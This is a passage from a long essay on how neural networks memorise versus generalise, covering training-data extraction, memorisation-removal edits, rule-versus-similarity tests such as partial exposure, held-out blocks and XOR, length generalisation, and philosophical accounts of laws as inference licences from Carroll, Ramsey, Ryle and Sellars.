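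Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, the highest of these estimates, it could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. If the estimate holds at that size, the model can store only a tiny part of its training text word for word.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, performance on new text got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once the set exceeded that capacity. They suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and therefore generalises. But running out of room can't be the only cause. At 3.6 bits per weight, the addition network had about thirty times the room it needed to store its training answers, and weight decay still led it to generalise.

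### Passages and whole books

An average of one bit for 520 tokens is compatible with a model that has memorised some texts word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated the test every ten characters through the whole book, and counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent. Reaching that threshold requires an average probability of about 87 per cent for each token, which a model almost never assigns to a long stretch of text it hasn't memorised.

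Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, had memorised *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book almost entirely. Given only the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it could produce nearly the whole book. A novel takes up little of such a model's capacity. At 8 bits per character, *The Great Gatsby* is about 2.2 million bits, while 70 billion weights at 3.6 bits each would hold 252 billion bits.

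Cooper and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why models memorise some texts and not others. Repetition is one known factor. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that models reproduce a passage more often when their training text contains more copies of it. When Morris and colleagues removed duplicates and used a large enough training set, their models completed passages from that set no more often than passages they had never seen. The completions that did succeed must have come from general knowledge of how text continues, but such knowledge couldn't explain a model reproducing a whole novel.

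Failure to extract a passage from a model doesn't prove that the model has kept nothing of it, because a stored observation can affect the model's probabilities even when the model can't reproduce it. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, the model couldn't complete any of the passages, but the researchers could tell quite reliably from its loss whether a passage had been in its training data.

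### Separating memory from reasoning

If a language model contains both general mechanisms and memorised passages, it might be possible to remove one and leave the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried this by examining how the loss changes as the weights change. A direction has high curvature if the loss rises steeply when the weights move along it. Suppose that a small move in one direction raises the loss by 1 on each of 1,000 passages, while a small move in another raises it by 100 on a single memorised passage and leaves the rest unchanged. The first move raises the average loss by 1, and the second by only 0.1. Averaged over enough text, directions that matter only for single passages therefore look almost flat.

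Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages for OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public. In three of its 32 MLP layers they removed the flattest components of two of the weight tables. Before the edit, the model completed 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised training passages exactly, and afterwards 3.4 per cent. For a separate set of famous quotations, the figure fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. The model's general predictions of text became somewhat worse. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

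| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions, with the source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions, from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit damaged in-weights information but left the model able to answer factual questions using in-context information, which fits the idea of separate stores well. However, it didn't damage all facts equally. Accuracy barely changed on questions about a country's largest city, but fell by 78 per cent on questions about the heads of companies, a much rarer subject in training text.

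Arithmetic is the surprising case, because it has rules. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or may calculate with precise mechanisms that it uses for little else. Their method can't distinguish these possibilities, because average curvature depends on how widely the model uses a component. A perfect rule for addition would have low average curvature if the model used it on few passages, just as a memorised telephone number would.

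The results for logic also need care. Merullo and colleagues give an example of improvement in which the model evaluates "False or not True and False", which is False. The original model answered True and the edited one answered False, but both wrongly evaluated "False or not True" as True. The original model then replaced the "and" with an "or". The edited model kept the "and", so its mistake didn't affect the answer, because anything joined to False by "and" is False. The scores show that the edit preserved whatever the model uses for such tasks, which need not be sound logical rules.

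The image version of the experiment comes closest to the past-tense debate. Merullo and colleagues trained a network to classify photographs, 10 per cent of which had been given random labels. The network repeated 81.6 per cent of those random labels. After an edit of the same kind, it repeated only 3.5 per cent, and the share of those photographs it labelled correctly rose from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. Its accuracy on new photographs also rose, from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The network already had the general ability, but the memorised exceptions had overridden it, much as "went" blocks "goed" in Pinker and Prince's theory. The edit may not have erased the exceptions completely, since Merullo and colleagues warn that memorised data can return with further training.

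### Two court rulings

In November 2025 two courts reached different answers on whether a model's weights contain copies of works. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that on 11 November the Munich court found for GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, holding that a language model's memorisation of song lyrics is itself reproduction under copyright law. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court was convinced that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics, and considered it irrelevant that the models store them as probability values. A week earlier, the High Court of England and Wales had decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*, about the image generator Stable Diffusion. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains that the judge held the model was not an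 "infringing copy" because its weights do not store copies of Getty's images. The rulings need not conflict about the facts, since models memorise some works and not others, and Getty had dropped its claim about the generator's outputs. The law firm Härting notes that OpenAI has announced an appeal against the Munich judgment, which was not yet binding. Tobitt (2025) reports that in December Getty received permission to appeal over the meaning of "infringing copy", which Getty argues does not require anyone to have made an actual copy.

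## Tests that separate a rule from similarity to past cases

Getting a model to recite a passage shows that it has stored the passage, but not how it answers questions that were not in its training data. On most of those questions, a rule and a judgement of similarity give the same answer, because a held-out case chosen at random usually has close neighbours in the training set. Researchers can look for inputs on which the two would give different answers. They can also remove the training cases most like the test case, retrain the network and see whether it still answers correctly.

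### One missing combination

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, borrowed a test of the first kind from psychology. Suppose a learner sees coloured shapes with made-up names. Green things are "dax" and purple things are "fep", whatever their shape, but the learner sees only three of the four combinations:

| | Diamond | Circle |
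|---|---|---|
| Green | dax | not shown |
| Purple | fep | fep |

The simplest rule that fits the table uses colour alone, so it classes a green circle as a dax. But a green circle shares one feature with the green diamond and one with the purple circle, so a learner that goes by overall similarity should be about equally likely to give either name. Dasgupta and colleagues call this design partial exposure because the learner has seen circles, but only purple ones.

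The three examples don't prove that the green circle is a dax, because a rule that only green diamonds are daxes fits them just as well. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that data never settle how to extend a pattern to new cases, and they use the test to see which extension a learner favours.

A learner might also find shapes easier to learn than colours. To check this, the researchers train it only on green diamonds and purple circles, where colour and shape predict the name equally well, and see which one it uses. They also train it only on green and purple diamonds. The green circle then resembles only the green diamonds, so a rule and similarity both make it a dax. They then measure how much accuracy drops when they add the purple circles. A learner that uses the colour rule should show no drop, since purple circles obey the rule too.

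The drop in accuracy was often large for the neural networks tested. One network judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the irrelevant feature was the word "film", which is equally common in both. When no training review contained the word, the network classified 84 per cent of the test reviews correctly. When the word appeared in training only in reviews of the opposite kind to the test reviews, it classified 30 per cent correctly. In another experiment, a network recognised 75 per cent of blond men as men when its training pictures included no blond women, but only 60 per cent when they did.

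The first network had apparently learned to treat "film" as a sign of the wrong answer, since its score of 30 per cent is too far below chance to be explained by a tie between two similar cases alone. The check for preferred features confirmed that it learned the word more easily than the sentiment. But with photographs of faces, there was still a drop for pairs of features that were equally easy to learn.

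A more basic limitation is that the test measures how many features a learner uses, and an exemplar model can also use just one. Take Nosofsky's formula with c = 4 and a learner that remembers each of the three items once. With equal attention to colour and shape, the green circle has a 47 per cent chance of being called a dax. With all the attention on colour, the chance is 96 per cent, although the model still answers from remembered cases. Passing the test therefore shows that the learner ignores shape, which it could do with a stored rule or with stored observations. Failing it is still good evidence that the learner doesn't have the colour rule.

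### The same test in the weights and in the prompt

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022), Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues gave small transformers the same test in two ways. In the first, the transformers learned the three combinations during training, storing the information in their weights, and then labelled the missing combination according to the rule every time.

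In the second, training taught the transformers only to use labelled examples in the prompt. Remembering the labels didn't help, because they changed from one prompt to the next, and a rule and similarity worked equally well. When the researchers put the three combinations in a prompt, the transformers chose each of the two competing labels about half the time. The prompt also included a third label, to check that they weren't choosing at random.

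So the same architecture can generalise in opposite ways, depending on whether it gets its information from training or from the prompt. This makes it risky to infer what a language model learned in training from tests that put examples in the prompt.

Chan and colleagues also tried the in-context version on language models. They told a model that a red triangle is "hib", a blue square is "fep" and a red square is "hib", then asked it to name a blue triangle. The colour rule gives "fep". The models already tended to go by colour, so the researchers measured how much the third example strengthened that tendency. The effect was clear in a model with 70 billion weights, smaller in one with 7 billion and almost absent in one with 1 billion. They didn't test in-weights generalisation in these models, because that would have meant controlling the training text.

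One proposed explanation is that language itself teaches large models to look for simple rules in a prompt. In support of this, small transformers applied the rule to new prompts once their training included prompts that required it, while making them bigger had no such effect. The explanation is plausible, but the language models differed from the small transformers in too many ways for the comparison to establish it.

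### Memorising and generalising strategies

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) show what happens inside a network when it uses a prompt in different ways. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences produced by Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities.

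A network trained on sequences from a set of Markov chains has two good ways to predict the next state. A generalising strategy estimates the probabilities from the current sequence. If state A has occurred four times and state B came next on three of them, the strategy gives B a probability of about three quarters when the sequence returns to A. This works for any chain. A memorising strategy uses the sequence to work out which of the training chains produced it, then looks up that chain's probabilities. It needs a shorter sequence, but goes wrong if the chain is new.

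The strategy the transformers ended up with depended on the number of training chains. They memorised when trained on few chains and generalised when trained on very many. In between, they generalised at first, then switched to memorising and failed on new chains, which is roughly grokking in reverse. Gibson and colleagues think the lower threshold in the number of chains depends on which circuit forms first, and the upper one on how many chains the network can encode.

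The strategies used different circuits. In the generalising strategy, the first attention layer recorded at each position which state had come just before. The second layer then found earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieved what had followed them. Researchers call this circuit an induction head. In the memorising strategy, the network combined evidence from the whole sequence into a summary of the chain, which later layers turned into that chain's probabilities.

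These circuits complicate the contrast between rules and observations. The induction head is a stored rule, because it handles every sequence with a single mechanism, but it works by looking up past cases in the prompt. The memorising circuit stores tables of probabilities, and each table is a small generalisation from many sequences. A network can therefore have a rule for using observations, or select among stored generalisations by similarity.

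### Removing a block of sums

In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) used the other kind of test, removing the similar cases. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, and a larger version on five tasks: ordinary addition, addition modulo 113, addition in base 9, calculating a + 2b + 3, and working out the numbers of chickens and rabbits from their total heads and legs.

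When the researchers trained models on a random 70 per cent of the cases, the models got all the others right. The researchers then used a method they call Leave-Square-Out, which for ordinary addition meant removing every sum in which both numbers were from 40 to 60 and training on the rest. This removed only 21 × 21 = 441 of the 10,000 sums, so the models had far more training data than before. They still answered correctly near the edges of the missing block but failed towards the middle.

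Holes appeared in all five tasks and wherever the researchers put the block. They remained when the researchers used 25 times as many sums and a proportionally larger block. A block about half as wide left no hole in GPT-2's addition, presumably because every sum in that block was close to a training sum.

When GPT-2 learned to write out its working digit by digit, the region of sums it got wrong changed shape. It could then do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The second sum needs the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and every sum with that step was in the block left out of training. The first needs only 4 + 4 there, a step that also occurs in the units column of many sums outside the block.

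Hu and colleagues call such steps "unit rules" and use them to distinguish rules from cases. A model reasons by rules if it needs only a finite set of unit rules that a training set of reasonable size can easily cover. Column addition needs about 200, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. At the other extreme, a model might need to have seen 42 + 57 itself to know that the answer is 99, in which case every sum is its own unit rule.

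This definition makes having a rule a matter of degree, which seems right. But its finiteness condition excludes nothing when the task is a closed table, since the 12,769 sums modulo 113 are also a finite set. A model could also satisfy the definition by memorising all 200 steps of column addition separately. It would then store a rule for combining the steps and 200 facts for the steps.

### What a hole is evidence of

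Hu and colleagues conclude that transformers solve these problems by relying on similar cases. They are describing behaviour, and don't claim that a model retrieves cases from anything like a database. Even so, the conclusion seems to conflict with the finding that small networks add using waves.

Researchers repeated the experiment with the networks and settings that Zhong and colleagues had used for addition modulo 59. They removed the pairs in which both numbers were between 21 and 37, about 8 per cent of all pairs, and trained five networks on the rest. All five gave wrong answers for removed pairs. Such networks reach full accuracy on less training data when the removed pairs are chosen at random.

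The result is strong evidence that those five networks lacked a single mechanism covering the whole table, because a network that scored every pair with the same waves should not fail in just one block. But the earlier researchers had analysed the internals of different networks. Removing cases and retraining produces a new network, and its failure doesn't show how the original one works. Training may produce a wave mechanism that covers the whole table only when the training pairs are spread across it.

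It also isn't clear that the missing pairs mattered because they were similar to the test pairs. These networks start with numbers as unrelated symbols, so renaming them doesn't affect training. If we double every number modulo 59, all the sums remain correct, since if a + b = c then 2a + 2b = 2c. But the numbers from 21 to 37 become the even numbers from 42 to 58 and the odd numbers from 1 to 15. Removing every pair drawn from this scattered set would therefore do the same damage, on average, as removing the solid block. The training data lacked any example of the 17 symbols for 21 to 37 combined with one another. The experiment is a large version of the green circle example, in which the learner knows both ingredients but has never seen them together.

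The training data also don't determine the answers in the block, because a function that follows the addition rule everywhere else and gives arbitrary answers there fits the data perfectly. People reject such a function because they expect one simple law, but a network will extend the rule to the block only if something in its design or training also favours a simple law. Wrong answers in the block can therefore mean that the network relies on past cases, or that it learned a different generalisation that also fits the data.

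Results from larger models give some support to the second reading. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, to add in base 9. When trained from random weights, it got only 30 per cent of the missing block right, against 92 per cent of held-out cases in a random split. When they started from the version already trained on ordinary text, there was no clear drop in accuracy in the missing block, but the drop returned when they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I. GPT-3.5, a larger model, got 97.5 per cent right inside a missing block that contained almost a fifth of all the sums.

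Hu and colleagues conclude from the return of the hole that earlier training gives a model biases that suit familiar digits, not a general ability to learn rules. They may be right, but earlier training also teaches a model a lot about how digits behave and nothing comparable about the letters A to I. That knowledge of digits narrows down what could belong in the missing block.

### Writing the rule out

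In another experiment, Hu and colleagues put examples of base-9 addition in a prompt for GPT-3.5. They picked 14 questions on which examples made a big difference. In all 14, examples that differed from the question by a single digit helped much more than random ones. Since the model seemed to learn little of the rule from examples, they then gave it the rule.

In rule-following fine-tuning, the prompt contains a short program for adding two numbers digit by digit, and the model learns to copy out each line as it applies it, along with the current values of the variables. Training used numbers of up to five digits. Llama-2-7B then added nine-digit numbers with about 91 per cent accuracy, compared with less than 40 per cent when it had learned to write out its working without the rule. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to exceed 95 per cent on twelve-digit numbers.

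The remaining errors were mostly slips in executing a line of the program, such as deleting two digits from a list instead of one. Removing the program from the prompt made little difference as long as the model still recited the lines in its answer. Performance got much worse when the model didn't recite them.

The text of the rule thus guides the model here, roughly as written entries guide an expert system. The ability to apply each line must come from the weights, and after fine-tuning the text can apparently come from them too. The experiment also shows that a model may be able to follow a written rule even if it fails to infer that rule from examples.

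### A case whose neighbours are all wrong

The strongest test for separating a rule from similarity uses a case where similarity must give the wrong answer. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026), a single-author preprint from the company Kortical, does this with XOR ("exclusive or"). The XOR of several bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Gray trained two-layer transformers on rows of 101 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value is the XOR of its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible patterns for three cells, and training never told the network the result for one of them. Suppose that the hidden pattern is 111, for which the right answer is 1. The other seven patterns are as follows:

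| Cells that differ from 111 | Patterns | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110, 101, 011 | 0 |
| 2 | 100, 010, 001 | 1 |
| 3 | 000 | 0 |

All the nearest neighbours give the wrong answer, because changing any one bit changes the correct answer. Counting every pattern equally also gives the wrong answer, 0, by four to three. Giving closer patterns more weight increases 0's share of the vote. With similarity e^(−d), where d is the number of bits that differ, the total is 1.15 for 0 and 0.41 for 1.

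Shifting attention, which let the exemplar model get the green circle right, doesn't work here. If differences in the three cells multiply the similarity by r₁, r₂ and r₃, the total for the right answer minus the total for the wrong one is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃) − 1. This is negative unless every factor is zero, in which case no remembered pattern has any influence. Gray proves similar results for several standard similarity-based prediction methods.

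The network can still learn the hidden entry, because the entry affects later values on which the network gets feedback. For example, in the row 0011100, the middle three cells show the hidden pattern. After one step, the middle five cells should be 10101, but the network gets no feedback on the central 1. If it predicts 0 there, giving 10001, then at the next step it will predict a 1 just to the left of the centre, where the correct value is 0, and it does get feedback on that error. Gray checked with a separate program that two steps are enough to determine the hidden values, while one step gives no information about them.

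The trained networks used this information in only some runs. Gray counted a run as successful if the network got at least 70 per cent of the hidden cases right. After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded, all of them with 010 or 101 as the hidden pattern. Gray trained for 220 passes on the other six patterns, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. All 40 runs for four of these patterns succeeded, but only 7 of the 20 runs for 000 and 111 did.

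Learning the hidden entry depended on predicting several steps ahead. Gray's main comparison used a different rule, based on five-cell patterns, with 8 of the 32 patterns hidden. The proofs about similarity don't apply to this rule. All ten runs succeeded when the network fed its predicted probabilities into the next step, which let gradient descent trace a later error back to its source. One run in ten succeeded when the network first rounded its predictions to 0 or 1, and none did when it predicted only a single step.

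In a second experiment, transformers trained on pairs of operations on whole numbers had to handle a pair left out of training. They averaged 42 per cent, while the best similarity method averaged 4 per cent. But a program that worked out a table for each operation and then tried every pair scored almost 100 per cent in the cases Gray lists.

Gray's results refute the claim that transformers can fill gaps only by similarity to training cases, if similarity means likeness between the inputs as given. The networks could still be using a measure of similarity that they learn. In the successful networks, simple classifiers could predict the hidden answers from activity in the later layers, so by then the networks had rearranged the patterns in a way that made similarity a good guide to the answers. Gray limits the conclusion accordingly and doesn't claim that large language models learn this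 way.

The results do not establish a stored rule either. Gray also shows how to build a transformer layer that computes any rule for three cells. The layer has eight units, each of which contributes the answer for one pattern. This is a lookup table, and training could fill in its eighth entry from errors at later steps. Gray analysed two fully successful networks and found that they compute XOR exactly, but notes that different circuits can compute the same function. An editing test like the one for Evans's language could show whether a network has one mechanism for all eight patterns or a separate one for each.

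### Inputs longer than any in training

A rule for adding or copying should work at every length, whereas a table of whole inputs is no use for inputs longer than any it contains. Success at new lengths, known as length generalisation, is therefore better evidence of a rule than success on more cases of the same length. Ordinary transformers are bad at it. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) describes one trained on strings of up to 40 symbols that reversed 40-symbol strings perfectly but did no better than chance at 50.

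They explain such failures with a theorem about what a learner's decisions depend on. Suppose a network reverses a string by storing each symbol under its position (first, second and so on). If no training string had more than 40 symbols, training never determined what the network should do with position 41. For any such network, another behaves identically on all the training strings but differently on a longer one. He and Wu compare this to Kripke's "quus", an operation that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

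Now suppose a learner has a counter that goes up by one for each symbol the learner hears and down by one for each symbol it repeats. Before repeating a symbol, the learner looks up what it heard when the counter last had its present value. It uses the counter's values only to check whether two of them are the same. Its next action depends on whether it is listening or answering, which symbol it hears and which symbol it finds. With two possible symbols, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations, and strings two symbols long are enough to produce them all. A learner that handles all eight correctly will reverse a string of any length that its memory can hold.

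He and Wu built a system on this principle. It was trained on strings of at most five symbols and, once its memory was enlarged, reversed a string of a million symbols without error. But He and Wu designed the memory themselves and trained only the part that controls it. Their design had already ruled out the alternatives that short strings can't exclude. A suitable design can also help transformers. He and Wu cite a transformer that encodes position by rotations with periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13, and copies strings of up to 5,005 symbols, the product of those periods.

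A transformer that fails at length 50 may still have a rule for shorter strings but encode position in a way that breaks down on longer ones. Success at much greater lengths rules out a store of whole cases. It supports a rule in Hu and colleagues' sense, a small set of steps that the system can reuse. The steps may still be separate entries, like the eight situations in reversing a string.

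## Inference licences: general statements as permits to infer

Someone who reasons "it is raining, so the streets will be wet" relies on something general about rain and streets. It could be a statement that the person believes and reasons from, or a readiness to infer wet streets from rain. Some philosophers have defended the second description even for laws that people can state. Their case begins with a comic dialogue about geometry.

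### Achilles and the Tortoise

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895) is about a single step in a proof from Euclid:

- A: Two things that both equal a third equal each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle both equal a third thing.
- Z: Those two sides equal each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force him to accept Z. Achilles replies that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has him write this down as premise C and accepts it, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that if A, B and C are all true, Z must be true, which becomes premise D, and so on. Some months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

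The Tortoise accepts every premise that Achilles adds, and all of them are true, but he never draws the conclusion, and adding another premise cannot replace that step. A reasoner must therefore have at least one rule that guides the step from premises to conclusion without itself being a premise. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who took the dialogue to show that learning to infer "is learning to do something". Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that the dialogue received no replies in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

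The regress doesn't show which rules have to work in this way. The Tortoise could end it by keeping A as a premise and adopting one very general rule for applying any general statement to a particular case. He could also end it by using A as the rule instead of a premise, which would take him straight from B to Z. Carroll's puzzle is therefore compatible with the view that laws are licences, but that view needs a further argument.

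### Ramsey's variable hypotheticals

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, gave such an argument in *General Propositions and Causality*, which he wrote in 1929. He died a few months later, and Richard Braithwaite published the paper in *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays* (1931).

A general statement about a limited group, such as the books on one shelf, is short for a conjunction, a list of statements joined by "and". Ramsey was interested in open generalisations such as "All men are mortal", which apply to anyone who ever turns up. His argument about these goes roughly as follows:

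1. If "All men are mortal" were a proposition, something true or false in the way that "Socrates is mortal" is, it would have to be an endless conjunction covering every man there is, was or will be.
2. It isn't a conjunction.
3. So it isn't a proposition.
4. To believe it is partly to say it, and partly to have a habit of believing, of any man who turns up, that he is mortal.
5. "All Fs are Gs" is therefore a rule for judging: "If I meet an F, I shall regard it as a G."

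Ramsey called such a rule a variable hypothetical. It is hypothetical because it begins with "if", and variable because F can be any case that arises.

Ramsey gave four reasons for the second premise. First, nobody can write the conjunction out. Second, nobody uses it as a conjunction, since we only ever apply "All men are mortal" to the man or men in question. Third, it goes beyond anything we know or need to know. Ramsey thought of an ordinary belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer", and a map extended to infinity would be useless for steering. Fourth, when we rely on a generalisation, what matters is how sure we are of the case in hand. Someone who is 99.99 per cent sure about each of 10,000 independent cases should be only about 37 per cent sure that they will all come out right. For 100,000 cases the chance is less than one in 20,000, but that doesn't make it unreasonable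 to rely on the rule for the next case.

The first premise is easier to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) explains that Ramsey had earlier adopted Ludwig Wittgenstein's view of general statements as possibly infinite conjunctions. If they could be propositions only in that way, giving up the view meant denying that they were propositions. Most logicians now would say that "All men are mortal" is true if every man is mortal, and that we can understand this without being able to list the men. Even if the first premise is false, the four reasons still support the fourth step directly, because they concern how people use generalisations and all suggest that a generalisation's function is to produce beliefs about particular cases.

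The mathematician Hermann Weyl anticipated Ramsey in 1921, when he called general statements in mathematics "instructions for judgements" and compared them to bank drafts, which aren't money but can be exchanged for it.

Ramsey's rules can also be weaker than laws. For example, a person's rule may be to expect any F they meet to be a G with a probability of 70 per cent. Ramsey called such a rule a chance, which makes a law a chance of 100 per cent. Rushing (2023), in *Decision and Theories in Ramsey's Philosophy*, reads both laws and chances as rules of deference, which a person follows in deciding how strongly to believe something.

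### How people disagree about a rule

If a law is a rule that someone has adopted, it can't be negated in the usual way. A person can lack the rule of regarding every F as a G, or have the opposite rule of regarding every F as something other than a G, but neither amounts to calling the first rule false. This makes disagreement look puzzling, because if two people only describe their own habits, they don't contradict each other any more than they would if one said "I went to Grantchester" and the other said "I didn't".

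Ramsey replied that people adopt these rules to deal with future cases. Two people with different rules disagree because they would form conflicting beliefs about some possible case, even if that case never turns up.

His main example is a man who has a cake and decides not to eat it because he thinks it would make him ill. We think he is mistaken, but his belief that if he eats the cake he will be ill is true on the simplest reading. On that reading, it means only that either he won't eat the cake or he will be ill, and he doesn't eat it.

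The simple reading badly misses the disagreement. Suppose the man thinks the cake would be 90 per cent likely to make him ill if he ate it, we think 10 per cent, and we all agree that there is only a 1 per cent chance he will eat it. He should then give "either I won't eat it or I'll be ill" a probability of 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9, or 99.9 per cent. We should give it 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1, or 99.1 per cent. Our probabilities for the statement differ by only 0.8 percentage points, although we differ by 80 points on whether the cake would make him ill if he ate it.

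The encyclopedia article *Ramsey test* quotes a footnote in which Ramsey describes how people argue about a question such as whether a man will be ill if he eats a cake. They add "he eats the cake" hypothetically to what they already know and argue on that basis. This explains the disagreement before the event. Afterwards, everybody knows that he didn't eat the cake and wasn't ill, so they no longer disagree about what happened. But the man still thinks he would have been ill, and we still think he wouldn't. Ramsey concluded that the difference must lie in the general rules that each side applies to any cake of that kind. He therefore rejected Mill's suggestion that past cases could serve every purpose that generalisations serve. We can't blame people for what they did without considering what would have happened if they had acted otherwise, and for that we need rules.

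One could object that there is also a fact about what would have happened, and that the man is wrong about it. Ramsey denied this. He thought it absurd to suppose that "If he had shuffled the cards, he would have dealt himself the ace" must be either clearly true or clearly false. He is persuasive about the cards, where we have no rule that gives an answer, but less so about the cake, since a chemist could analyse what is in it.

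### Ryle's inference tickets

Gilbert Ryle reached a similar view from an argument like Carroll's. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) attacked the doctrine that actions are intelligent only because the person considers propositions while performing them. He imagined a pupil who understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The pupil lacks an ability, so telling the pupil that the conclusion follows only adds another statement, which the pupil may accept without being able to use it. Colburn, in *Logic and Professor Ryle*, traces how Ryle developed this between 1945 and 1952 into the view that principles of inference are rules of performance.

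In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle extended the idea to laws of nature. On his account, a law is an inference ticket that entitles its holder to move from some statements of fact to others. For example, the law that sugar dissolves in water entitles its holder to move from "this lump of sugar is in water" to "it will dissolve". It also lets them explain why a lump has disappeared, or make one disappear on purpose. *Normative Inference Tickets*, which traces the phrase "inference ticket" to Ryle's book, stresses the contrast between a commitment to a particular matter of fact and a conditional commitment to draw certain conclusions in certain circumstances.

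Ryle treated statements about abilities and tendencies in the same way. "This glass is brittle" is an inference ticket that applies to only one object. It allows us to infer from a blow that the glass will break, but it doesn't report a hidden event in the glass. *Philosophy and the Vision of Language* describes ascribing a skill or tendency as operating among statements of fact, not as adding another.

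Ryle's essay "'If', 'So', and 'Because'" (1950) explains how a ticket differs from its use. We can compare three sentences:

| Sentence | What the speaker does |
|---|---|
| If today is Monday, tomorrow is Tuesday. | Shows the ticket |
| Today is Monday, so tomorrow is Tuesday. | Makes the journey |
| Tomorrow is Tuesday because today is Monday. | Explains one fact by another |

People can accept the "if" sentence without knowing what day it is, just as they can hold a ticket and never travel. The "so" sentence commits the speaker to both its premise and its conclusion. According to Ryle, the "if" sentence isn't a missing premise of the "so" sentence, because the argument applies it and doesn't start from it. Similarly, a ticket from London to Oxford isn't one of the stations on the way. If somebody challenges the argument, the speaker may produce the "if" sentence, much as a passenger shows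 a ticket to an inspector.

Ryle's licence concerns being entitled to infer, whereas Ramsey's rule concerns being ready to, since it is about what "I shall" do and he identified having it with having a habit. Suppose that someone with such a habit meets an F and, for once, doesn't regard it as a G. On Ramsey's wording, this shows that the habit is weaker than we thought, but it is hard to say that the person has made a mistake. Teichmann (2014), in *Ryle on hypotheticals*, suggests a more impersonal version, "If one meets an F, one should regard it as a G". Because this rule is about what one should do, the person has broken it.

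The ticket metaphor has its limits too. A ticket to Oxford permits its holder to go there without obliging them to, but someone who accepts that the powder in the jar is arsenic and that arsenic is poisonous can't reasonably refuse to conclude that the powder is poisonous. Unlike Ramsey, Ryle also allowed that laws are true or false, though he thought the truths they state are of a different type from statements of fact.

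### Sellars and the missing premise

The usual objection to inference licences about particular subjects, such as rain, is that the argument "it is raining, so the streets will be wet" is incomplete. On this view, the speaker has left out an obvious premise, "whenever it rains, the streets get wet". Once we restore it, the argument is good because of its logical form. A single formal rule covers this argument and countless others, so we don't need a separate rule about rain.

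In "Inference and Meaning" (1953), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars defended material rules of inference, which are good because of their subject matter. At one extreme of the views he set out, material rules help give words their meanings. At the other, the supposed inferences are only associations of ideas, to which people add the word "therefore". The missing-premise view lies in between, but Sellars thought it could not account for statements about what would happen.

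Suppose that every coin in someone's pocket is silver. It doesn't follow that this copper penny would be silver if it were in the pocket. The generalisation is true only as a record of what happens to be there. "Whenever it rains, the streets get wet" has to be more than such a record, because we are willing to say on a dry day that the streets would be wet if it were raining. The missing premise must therefore be something like "if it were to rain, the streets would get wet".

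But according to Sellars, someone who asserts this is endorsing the step from rain to wet streets. The sentence expresses the material rule, even though it looks like a description. So the defender of the missing premise has restated, as a premise, the rule it was supposed to make unnecessary. Ramsey's cake raises the same difficulty, because the disagreement there is also about what would have happened, which a plain record of events cannot capture.

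Sellars was arguing partly against Rudolf Carnap, who had allowed that a language might have rules based on laws of nature as well as rules of logic, but thought the first kind optional. Sellars argued that a language without them would have no way to talk about what would happen if things were different. He concluded that these material rules are indispensable and partly determine what descriptive words mean.

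Robert Brandom, developing Sellars's ideas, emphasised a second difficulty for the missing-premise view. Further information can spoil a material inference, but not one whose conclusion follows by logical form alone. From "I strike this dry match" one can infer that it will light, but not if the match is in a room without oxygen. The premise "whenever anyone strikes a dry match, it lights" is therefore false. To make it true we would have to list every exception, and nobody who strikes a match has such a list in mind. So the missing-premise view attributes to ordinary reasoners either a false belief or one they couldn't state in full.

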